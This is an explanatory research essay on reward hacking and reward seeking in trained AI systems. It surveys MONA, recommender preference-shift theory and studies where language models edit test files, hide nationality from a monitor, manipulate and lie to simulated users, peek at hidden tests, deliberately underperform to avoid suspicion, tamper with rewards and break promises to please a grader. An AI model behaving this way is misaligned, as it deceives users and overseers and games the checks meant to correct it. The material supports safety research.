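Suppose one agent always cooperates and another always defects. If each stays in its own copy of the game, the cooperator averages 0 and the defector averages −½, so selection keeps the cooperator. If they swap places after every step, the cooperator always arrives where the other has just defected and gets −1, while the defector gets ½. Selection then keeps the defector, and defecting is the intended behaviour in this test.

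In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in every run.

The method did not work in the simulated recommender. Combined with selection, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies diverge, and a recommendation that suits one audience may not suit another. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, but real users talk to one another.

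### The same rewards over a longer horizon

Later experiments used language models and changed how far back training assigns credit for a reward. In the MONA experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and their short-sighted version the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the loan task, the model summarised each application and then decided on the loan from its summary, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the synthetic data, cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. The model given ordinary training scored higher than was possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell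 sharply. The model trained on one step at a time was unaffected by the change and scored about as well as was possible without knowing the nationality.

In a separate analysis, the researchers gave the model a frozen decision-maker. They found that under ordinary training, the model first learned to pass on the nationality in a way that needed little coordination between the two steps. Later it learned a better way, in which the summary and the decision depended on each other.

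In the camera experiment, the researchers could set the horizon to any number of steps, which allowed a finer comparison. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but when approval was noisier, very short horizons kept it from doing the job at all. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without any tampering at some intermediate horizon.

These results are strong evidence that the same rewards can produce very different behaviour. Whether the objective also stayed the same depends partly on how it is defined. If it is the reward at each step, only the algorithm changed, but if it is the sum of rewards over a given period, changing the horizon changed the objective too. Krueger's result at an interval of 1 is harder to explain as a change of objective, because the outer loop never used more than one step's reward.

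### When developers do the selecting

Few companies run population-based training on a live service, but many compare several versions of a system and build the next one from the winner. The essay *Non-myopia stories* treats this practice as a weak outer loop and leaves open whether the selection is strong enough to produce behaviour directed at outcomes beyond a single training episode.

In the two tests, selection needed large populations and short intervals, whereas a company might compare a handful of versions every few months. Population-based training also copies a learner's parameters, so the learner's behaviour passes directly to the next generation. A developer who copies only the winning settings and trains a new network from scratch passes on much less of that behaviour. But 20 learners were enough to strengthen the effect in the simulated recommender, and companies often start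 the next round of training from the best existing model.

How a company tests its versions probably matters as well. If it assigns each user to one version for three months, a version that makes its users more predictable will get the benefit in its own score. If the company instead assigned users to a random version at every visit, most of the benefit would go to other versions, much as in context swapping. Reassigning users at every visit would weaken selection for influence on users, but it would also miss slow effects that the company might want to know about, such as users getting bored.

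Selection does not always lead to more gaming than ordinary training. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* by testing many slightly altered copies of a model's parameters and moving the parameters towards the copies that scored well. They report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an altered copy usually cannot make its own later tasks easier, whereas the learners in the Krueger tests always could.

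## When the input is a person's preferences: the effect of the time horizon

The designer of a simulated recommender can decide that users' interests should stay the same. Real people's preferences change, and some people want help changing theirs. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant cannot obey both instructions. If training rewards it for Alice's future satisfaction, it may score better by soothing her worries about her health than by helping her eat well.

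### A reward function that can change

The standard model of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for whatever in a person's mind affects their ratings, including tastes, beliefs and moods. Each action can change both the state of the world, s, and the person's θ. The same person can therefore rate the same event differently at different times, and a designer has to choose which ratings to add up.

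One option is *real-time reward*, which scores each step with the preferences the person has at that step:

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the system's action at step t. A recommender that maximises clicks by reinforcement learning comes close to this, because a click reflects what the user likes when they click.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the system with a policy of doing nothing, under which people's preferences would still develop. A system influences a person if it makes any course of development more or less likely than it would be under that policy. An objective gives an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This is the broad definition mentioned earlier, which includes side effects. The comparison is awkward for a news feed, which has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing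 nothing and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his usual self at the next step. His ratings depend on which of the two he currently is:

| Bob now | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of conspiracy content |
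|---|---|---|
| Usual self | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts as his usual self, so he rates the first piece of conspiracy content at −100 and each later one at +100. The total real-time reward depends on how many steps the system counts:

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |

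A system that maximises reward over one or two steps does not try to change Bob. Over three or more steps, the policy that maximises reward is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Every rating accurately records what Bob thinks at the time, so this is not a measurement error.

A defender of real-time reward could argue that Bob is better off converted if his ratings are accurate, but only by assuming that a rating of 100 from the conspiracy theorist can make up for a rating of −100 from the usual Bob. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could establish this. If the usual Bob knew how the system used his ratings, he could give a rating of −1,000 to protect himself. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and this could continue indefinitely.

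### When a long horizon guarantees influence

Their Theorem 1 shows that the result is not peculiar to Bob's numbers. It covers problems that meet these conditions:

- The problem is finite, and nothing in it happens by chance.
- The person has only two possible reward functions, the original (θ₀) and a changed one (θ₁).
- The system can reach a state where a particular action changes θ₀ into θ₁.
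- Nothing can change θ₁ back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step in the long run if the system follows policy π from state s with a person whose preferences are θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the person. Then, once the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile.

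The proof works because the system loses a fixed amount of reward in reaching and exerting the influence, while its total gain afterwards grows with every step. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing. But suppose his conversion were permanent and the converted Bob rated conspiracy content at only 11, one point above what his usual self gives to doing nothing. The system would lose 110 points on the first step (−100 instead of 10) and gain 1 on each later step, so influencing him would give a higher total for any horizon of at least 112 steps.

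The theorem applies to optimal policies, which training may not find, and assumes that rewards are not discounted. In the example with the rating of 11, a discount factor below about 0.991 would leave the later gains too small to offset the loss in the first step. The result is still a serious warning for anyone who extends the horizon of a system that learns from live ratings, because even a tiny lasting advantage can outweigh an initial loss if the horizon is long enough.

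### Three effects of the horizon

Researchers have given conflicting advice about time horizons. Some recommend short horizons to avoid incentives to influence people's preferences, others have found such incentives with a one-step horizon, and others suggest that a longer horizon can remove some of them. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by pointing out that the horizon has three separate effects.

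The time horizon limits which kinds of influence are possible. If it takes 20 conversations to change someone's mind about a subject, a system whose training episodes last 10 conversations can't do so within an episode. A longer horizon allows slower kinds of influence as well as the quick ones.

The horizon also affects whether the system gains by influencing someone when it can. With a horizon of two steps, the system could convert Bob, but it would earn 0 instead of 20. While it is changing someone, the system gives up what it could otherwise have earned, and a short horizon may end before it makes up the loss.

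Both of these effects favour short horizons, but a short horizon can also leave out losses that influence causes later. The standard example is clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes readers trust the service less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader clicks 5 times per visit on ordinary news and 8 times on clickbait, but that a reader who has seen clickbait clicks only 2 times on every later visit, whatever is shown. A system that maximises clicks over one visit shows clickbait, which gets 8 clicks instead of 5. Over ten visits, it gets 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 clicks, while ordinary news would have got 10 × 5 = 50.

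A system that counts two visits does better by starting with news, since news followed by clickbait earns 13 and clickbait followed by anything earns 10. If the reader leaves after a fixed number of visits, the best plan ends with clickbait, because there are no later visits for a loss of trust to affect. If the system instead makes a new two-visit plan at every visit, it chooses news as the first step each time and never shows the clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test was successful.

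All three effects can occur in one problem. In another of the paper's examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. The influence takes two steps to work, and each of those steps gives a reward of −10. After that, the reward starts at 9 and falls by 1 at each step.

| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from influence | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Not yet possible | Do nothing |
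| 5 | 5 | 4 | Do nothing |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Do nothing |

A developer who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 16 would find no incentive for influence and might wrongly assume that there was none in between. A real service can influence its users in many ways at once, and the incentive for each exists over its own range of horizons. A company that extends the horizon until the system has no incentive to use clickbait may have made it long enough for the system to learn to foster addictive habits in users. Carroll and colleagues present this case as hypothetical and say it is an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

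It can also be hard to tell what horizon a system has. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how it would affect watch time for the whole session. The system seemed myopic because it looked only one recommendation ahead, but how long a session lasts depends on what the system shows later. Each time the developers retrain the predictor on data from the latest version, its estimates reflect that version's later choices, and picking the video with the highest estimate then improves on that version.

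This amounts to policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the estimates are accurate enough, the process ends with the policy that maximises watch time over the session. The predictor learns by ordinary supervised updates, and the system compares actions when it picks the video with the highest prediction. A real service may fall well short of that maximum, because its estimates are imperfect and its users keep changing.

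### Which Bob the designers meant to serve

The view that influence shows a badly specified objective depends on facts about what the designers meant. Suppose they meant the system to do what Bob wants. In his usual state, Bob wants it never to show him conspiracy theories, even when he has come to believe them. When he does believe them, he wants it always to show them, even after he has stopped believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*.

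Most people would side with the usual Bob. But the same numbers also describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad she did and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the energetic Diana, although others would call the nudges paternalistic. If it is right to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, no formula that uses only the ratings and the effects of actions can get both cases right, because those are identical in the two cases.

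This undermines the last step of the argument about flawed objectives, which assumes that some objective would have expressed everything the designers meant. If they never decided which version of a user counts, they had no complete intention for the system to depart from, and the influence shows that they left this question open. They could settle it by making a person's earlier refusal final. That would protect Bob, but it would also stop Diana's trainer, and it could stop a therapy chatbot from helping a patient who at first defends an unhealthy habit.

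The argument still holds when all versions of a person agree. Suppose someone's original self rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Both would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward favours the influence because the changed person rates everything higher. The objective is clearly at fault here, since it recommends something the person doesn't want either before or after the change.

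### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows how optimising each one would affect Bob if he starts as his usual self and the system has at least three steps, except that the myopic objective counts only one step at a time.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Favours making people easier to please |
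| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in the starting preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still cause influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only among policies that leave preferences on their natural course | Leaves him alone | May rule out almost everything useful |
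| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Leaves him alone | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Often allows only doing nothing |

Optimising final reward is even more dangerous than optimising real-time reward. With a horizon of only one step, it leads to converting Bob, because Bob rates the conversion at 100 when he looks back on it.

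Initial reward scores the system by fixed preferences, so the system gains nothing by giving Bob new ones that are easier to satisfy. This works if Bob is his usual self when developers learn his preferences. But if he happens to be a conspiracy theorist at that moment, the system's best policy is to keep him one. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him again, even though he would by then object. Learning his preferences again every month might not help, because if Bob were still a conspiracy theorist, he would express the same preferences each time.

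Optimising initial reward can also change the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The system pushes him into poetry because his initial preferences rate it highly. He then comes to hate it and rates each further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him. Natural-shifts reward has the same problem, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the system had done nothing. Path-specific objectives that use a natural course of opinion belong in the same group as natural-shifts reward.

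ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", tries to avoid choosing between the versions. It accepts a policy π only if

expected total under R_θ from π ≥ expected total under R_θ from doing nothing

for every θ that the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version of the person without making things worse for another. Influence is allowed if no version of the person would rather the system had done nothing.

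This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's future selves in the two careers disagree about which is better, but both prefer either career to staying undecided, and so does Taylor now. The system may therefore encourage either one. For Bob, any conspiracy content lowers the total as rated by his usual self, so the system must do nothing. The rule also stops Diana's trainer.

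*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a later paper on how AI systems should handle changing values, concludes that this kind of caution makes alignment trivial unless designers add a way to judge changes in preferences. The criticism is fair for Bob and Diana, but not for Taylor. Carroll and colleagues accept that designers must either risk doing too little or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously hopeful that an acceptable compromise exists, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

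### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

A system with a short horizon cannot learn slow ways of changing people, but it also ignores the clicks that clickbait loses later. MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), the training method described earlier, is meant to keep the benefit without the drawback. It trains the system to optimise only one step ahead, and an overseer supplies the foresight through approval. In the clickbait example, an overseer who expected the lost trust to reduce later clicks by more than 3 could lower the approval for clickbait by that amount, and a system optimising only one visit ahead would then show the news.

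Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for *multi-step reward hacks*, in which an agent needs at least two steps together to get a high score in an unwanted way. To apply it to a neural network, they cut each recorded episode into single steps, added the approval to each step's reward, and ran the usual policy-gradient update. They tested it on the three tasks described earlier, in which an agent writes its own tests, summarises loan applications or pushes boxes in view of a camera.

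The test-writing task used 649 short programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the model's program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The reward included a small penalty for long code, which probably encouraged the solution that did nothing.

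In the loan task, a correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could be right at most 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and only the ordinary model beat that limit. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned reward *for* mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed nationality only indirectly. They think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The result is therefore good evidence that the model learned a hidden way to earn reward through ordinary training, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused the model to hide it.

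The camera task gives the clearest evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentive rather than just keeping it from discovering the hack. On a 16-square grid, in episodes of at most 50 steps, the agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. Farquhar and colleagues started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, it stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in a single box, in about as many training steps as an agent starting from scratch. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

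However, a shorter horizon does not guarantee better behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues built a small problem where an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible total, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. An agent can also carry out the first half of a hack without planning to, because that half happens to bring immediate reward. Since MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, developers also have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

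MONA's designers gave move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol as an example of a good strategy that MONA would probably miss. Experts took the move for a blunder until the game was over. Because MONA can miss good strategies, its designers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks developers could probably still notice and correct.

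Better forecasts do not always improve oversight. Suppose the overseer of the loan task asks a prediction market how useful each summary will be. Traders may notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was useful.

The best agent that Heath trained with learned approval rarely did the intended task, but it had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath attributes the poor result to too little optimisation, so it is weak evidence both that learned approval makes agents useless and that they would still avoid hacking after full training. The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval came from data that the original team released.

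None of these tasks involves a person whose preferences change, which would again raise the question of whose ratings count. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward that the best policy would go on to earn, MONA finds the same policy as a perfect long-horizon optimiser. This is reassuring when the task has a correct reward function, but with three steps to go and real-time reward as the measure, it means that Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first piece of content earns −100 + 200 = 100, where the 200 is approval for the two happy steps that follow, while doing nothing earns 10 + 20 = 30. If the overseer instead judged the later steps by Bob's usual preferences, the first piece of content would score −100 − 200 = −300 and the system would leave him alone. Both overseers predict the future equally well, but they judge it by different versions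 of Bob's preferences.

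## What language models do to the feedback that trains them

To get feedback on a language model, developers run tests on the code it writes, ask people or other models to rate its answers, and use a program to turn the results into a reward. A model could raise its reward by exploiting the tests, influencing the raters, or altering the program. By late 2026, researchers had found many cases of models exploiting tests and had trained models that manipulate simulated raters. They had found far fewer cases of models altering the reward program, mainly in experiments designed to allow it.

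### Exploiting the tests

Companies train language models extensively on programming tasks, which a computer can mark by running unit tests (small checks that a piece of code gives the right output). Developers use the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on automatic marks like these.

Redwood Research trained two models this way to study reward hacking, one from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and one from Kimi K2.5. The training rewarded every accepted solution, regardless of how the model reached it, and both models learned to edit the test files. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes the two models and uses them in a separate experiment, discussed below.

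The objective was at fault because a program can pass its tests without working. The training method also contributed, because nobody supervised the steps that led to a solution. Since the test files determined the reward, editing them was reward tampering as well as specification gaming. This doesn't make either model a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. A model could learn to edit test files as a fixed habit, much as it might learn to mark every difficult test to be skipped, without pursuing reward more generally.

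More widely used models also look for the tests used to grade them. Højmark and colleagues collect several cases from other organisations' reports. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden set of tests. METR recorded the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tried in that setup. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

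Both models obtained information about the marking but did not change the marking. These cases are weak evidence about what training favoured, because a persistent problem solver might look for the answers whatever its training had rewarded. They are better evidence that capable models notice such opportunities, which is one of the conditions of the argument that pursuing an outcome means pursuing its inputs.

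### Working on the person who rates

In the best-known experiment on raters, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and an algorithm called KTO made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

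They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

| Conversation | What the user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip, where the booking tool fails | Not hearing about an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
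| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy and political conversations, the model finds out what the user already wants to hear and says it. In the booking conversation, it gives the user false information about what happened, which is close to the reward-input tampering in the grid with fake diamonds. The user can't see that the tool failed, just as the reward function there doesn't distinguish fake diamonds from real ones. In the advice conversation, the model changes what the user does next, which raises the user's later ratings. This is the clearest case of optimisation pressure affecting a person, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

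None of this needed a long horizon. The therapy and political conversations lasted a single exchange and the other two lasted two exchanges.

In another version of the therapy conversation, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. To see why training would favour this, take a made-up example in which 20 of 1,000 users are gullible. Encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of the gullible users and 5% of the others, while sensible advice gets one from 20% of the gullible users and 80% of the others.

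| Policy | Thumbs-up from 20 gullible users | Thumbs-up from 980 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Encouragement for gullible users only | 18 | 784 | 802 |

Targeting gullible users raises the total by less than 2%, so a developer watching the average rating would hardly notice. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing no gullible users.

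Williams and colleagues blame imperfect feedback, not their algorithm, which is close to the view that influence on the rater is a sign of a flawed objective. They found similar results with a variant of another method, Expert Iteration. But both methods sample replies and strengthen the ones with high ratings, so both reinforce replies that get high ratings by influencing the rater. The similar results therefore don't count against the view that the training method determines whether a model learns to influence its rater.

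The harmful behaviour is unlikely to have come from imitating stories about scheming AIs, because it appeared within a few rounds in a model that had already been through safety training and behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of the advice conversations. A larger doubt is that most of the users were simulated by the same kind of model as the one in training, and the researchers wrote the gullible users' backgrounds to make their gullibility apparent. A model that can exploit these simulated users might find real users harder to read.

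Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations helped somewhat more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The researchers also let the trained models write private reasoning before answering. Some of it looked strategic, but most of it justified whatever training had rewarded. A model's account of its motives is therefore a poor guide to why it manipulates someone, and later researchers have looked for tests that don't depend on that account.

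### Altering the program that computes the reward

The main historical evidence here is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues investigated whether language models would tamper with their rewards. Turner's figure of 8 cases in 33,000 trials, or roughly one in 4,000, comes from this study.

That is rare, but training could still strengthen it. If a model tampered at that rate in a training run of 100,000 episodes, with the same opportunity in each, it would tamper about 24 times. Whether tampering then became more common would depend on how much reward it received compared with the alternatives.

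*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) gives an example of training that does strengthen this behaviour. In one of its four controlled environments, language models learned to manipulate a score field that the researchers had left exposed. In others, they learned to act safely only when a situation looked like a test, to overstate their confidence in their answers, or to copy text that an automatic measure favoured. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed level or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

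The result supports the view that the details of training determine whether optimising an outcome also optimises the variables that feed it, because the models had an easy way to reach the score and training rewarded them for using it. It doesn't show that a model would search for a way to reach a well-protected score.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) raised the possibility that cheating on tests could lead to worse behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, this work and others found that training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. They think this happens because the model starts to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. They also cite both Anthropic studies for the possibility that such a model might, in the extreme, try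 to seize control of the reward process.

Another explanation is that a model that has read many stories about dishonest AIs might treat its own cheating as a sign that it is one of them, and behave accordingly. In a remedy called inoculation prompting, developers change the training instructions to fit the rewarded behaviour, for instance by saying that a hack is allowed. This partly reduces the spread of bad behaviour, even though the same hacks still earn reward. The meaning of the hack in context therefore seems to matter as well as the reward. This fits both the explanation from stories and the idea that a model learns to pursue approval against its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues note that undesirable generalisation can remain even with this remedy.

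The explanation for a recent incident is open to a similar dispute. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, says that models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and mentions a takeover of an internal computer cluster used for evaluations. Meinke, who worked on the Højmark study, points out that training had surely never rewarded these acts, and attributes them to a general pursuit of high reward. That is plausible, but a model that had only learned to finish its task by any means might have done the same.

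### Why pleasing a grader is not the same as altering it

A grader is whatever scores a model's output, such as a set of tests, a person or another model. A student who wants a high mark can please the grader by writing what the examiner likes to read, or alter the result by breaking into the office and changing the mark. Only the second method interferes with how marks are produced.

Discussions of language models often run this distinction together with another one. Meinke separates reward hacking, which means an unintended action that earns high reward, from reward seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. A model can do either without the other:

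| | Reasons about what will be rewarded | Doesn't reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended action with high reward | Writes in the answers to the tests after judging that this will score better | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles because that earns points |
| Intended action | Decides not to write in the answers because a grader would probably notice | Solves the task |

In any of these four cases, the model can leave the grader unchanged. Meinke sometimes prefers to call reward seeking "grader-sycophancy", since the model may be trying to please an imagined overseer without thinking about its training reward.

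A reader of *Physics of RL* illustrated the missing distinction with an agent that is meant to make someone healthier and is rewarded according to the person's heart rate, sleep and step count. The agent might suggest a good exercise routine, as intended. It might force the person to exercise by threatening to kill them, which does produce the steps. Or it might set its own reward to the highest possible value and stop anyone from changing it back. An agent could do either of the first two while treating the way its reward is calculated as fixed. It would do the third only if it treated the calculation as something it could change, or if it had changed the calculation by chance and that behaviour had been reinforced.

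The difference matters to developers because a better grader improves the behaviour of a model that aims only to please it. If the grader starts to check for honesty, the model becomes honest whenever it predicts a check. A better grader doesn't improve the behaviour of a model that would alter it, and may give that model a reason to get around it. Pleasing a grader can still do harm, as the forced exercise shows. When the grader is a person, pleasing them can also alter them, because someone who hears only agreement may change their views and rate later answers by the new ones.

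To test whether a model alters a grader to get more reward, researchers would have to hold the grader's preferences fixed and vary only whether altering it increases the reward. Suppose a model has to write a program and can also open a file that contains its score. In one version of the task, the file determines the reward, and in the other, the model is told that the file is a copy nobody reads. If the model edited the file in 60% of attempts when it determined the reward and in 5% when it didn't, most of the editing would be due to the effect on reward. If the figures were 6% and 5%, confusion or imitation would be a better explanation.

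The two versions would also need the same instructions, the same difficulty, the same reward for an honest program and the same risk of getting caught. The model would have to believe that the grader disapproves of editing the file. Otherwise it might edit the file because it thought the grader wanted that, and the test would then be measuring its wish to please.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

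Højmark and colleagues did the opposite experiment. They changed only the model's beliefs about what its grader rewarded, and gave it no new way to alter the grader. They asked whether a model follows its grader or the people it is supposed to serve. Usually nobody can tell, because graders mostly reward what users and developers want.

Capable models tend to recognise a test when the prompt states the grader's preference. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore trained beliefs about preferences into the model with synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, memos and academic papers. Each set of about 4,600 documents described a world in which someone had a particular preference, but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

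Most of the beliefs concerned unimportant matters of style. In Python, for example, programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks without changing what the program does. One set of documents might state that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards double quotes, and another that OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes.

The experiment turned out to need two opposing preferences, because in early versions a model taught only one party's preference inferred that others shared it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law. Similarly, a model that aimed only to serve users might adopt the grader's style because it inferred that users liked it too.

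The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite worlds. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotes, the measure is

R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − R(grader wants single, leadership wants double)

A positive number means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. A model that simply tends to use double quotes would use them at the same rate in both worlds and score 0. The two worlds have the same task, starting model and amount of text about each party, and differ only in which party has which preference.

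To check the method, the researchers first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In nearly all comparisons, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four kinds of task. The researchers think that version had learned its role least well, and the original model had already favoured the grader.

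### What happened to o3 during training

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3, which are copies saved at different points in its training. All four came from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

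On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law (the control). When neither party was the grader, the preference changed little. The shift towards the grader is therefore unlikely to have come simply from later checkpoints absorbing documents better, since that should have affected every pair. The shift was clear on short programming problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and mixed on two other kinds of task.

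The promise task also gave the most striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task it could finish only with that tool. This time the documents concerned honesty. In one world, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs.

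| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were 0.87/0.13 ≈ 6.7 in one world and 0.09/0.91 ≈ 0.1 in the other, a factor of nearly 70. For the early checkpoint, the factor was about 2. The researchers prefer to compare odds because a percentage that starts near 0 or 100 can't move much further in that direction. They found a similar difference between the checkpoints in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify figures in a report to regulators.

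The 87% figure is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not teach it to lie. Instead, learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour. This is encouraging in one way, because the model could readily become honest. But in the world where the model broke its promise 87% of the time, OpenAI's leadership also wanted honesty, and that preference had little effect.

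The experiment is good evidence that long training on reward can make a model attend to what its grader rewards. This counts against any version of the third view on which trained models only ever pick up habits unrelated to reward. The result fits the weaker claim that what a model learns depends on the course of its training, since an earlier copy from the same run behaved quite differently. It also somewhat supports the idea that more training brings a system closer to pursuing the outcome itself.

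It does not refute Turner's prediction. A model that breaks its promise also finishes the task, so it never has to choose between reward and finished work. It deceives the supervisor but doesn't try to change the grader or the reward. Højmark and colleagues define a model as seeking reward to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its actions. This definition is much easier to satisfy than Turner's, and they intend it to apply whether the model values approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

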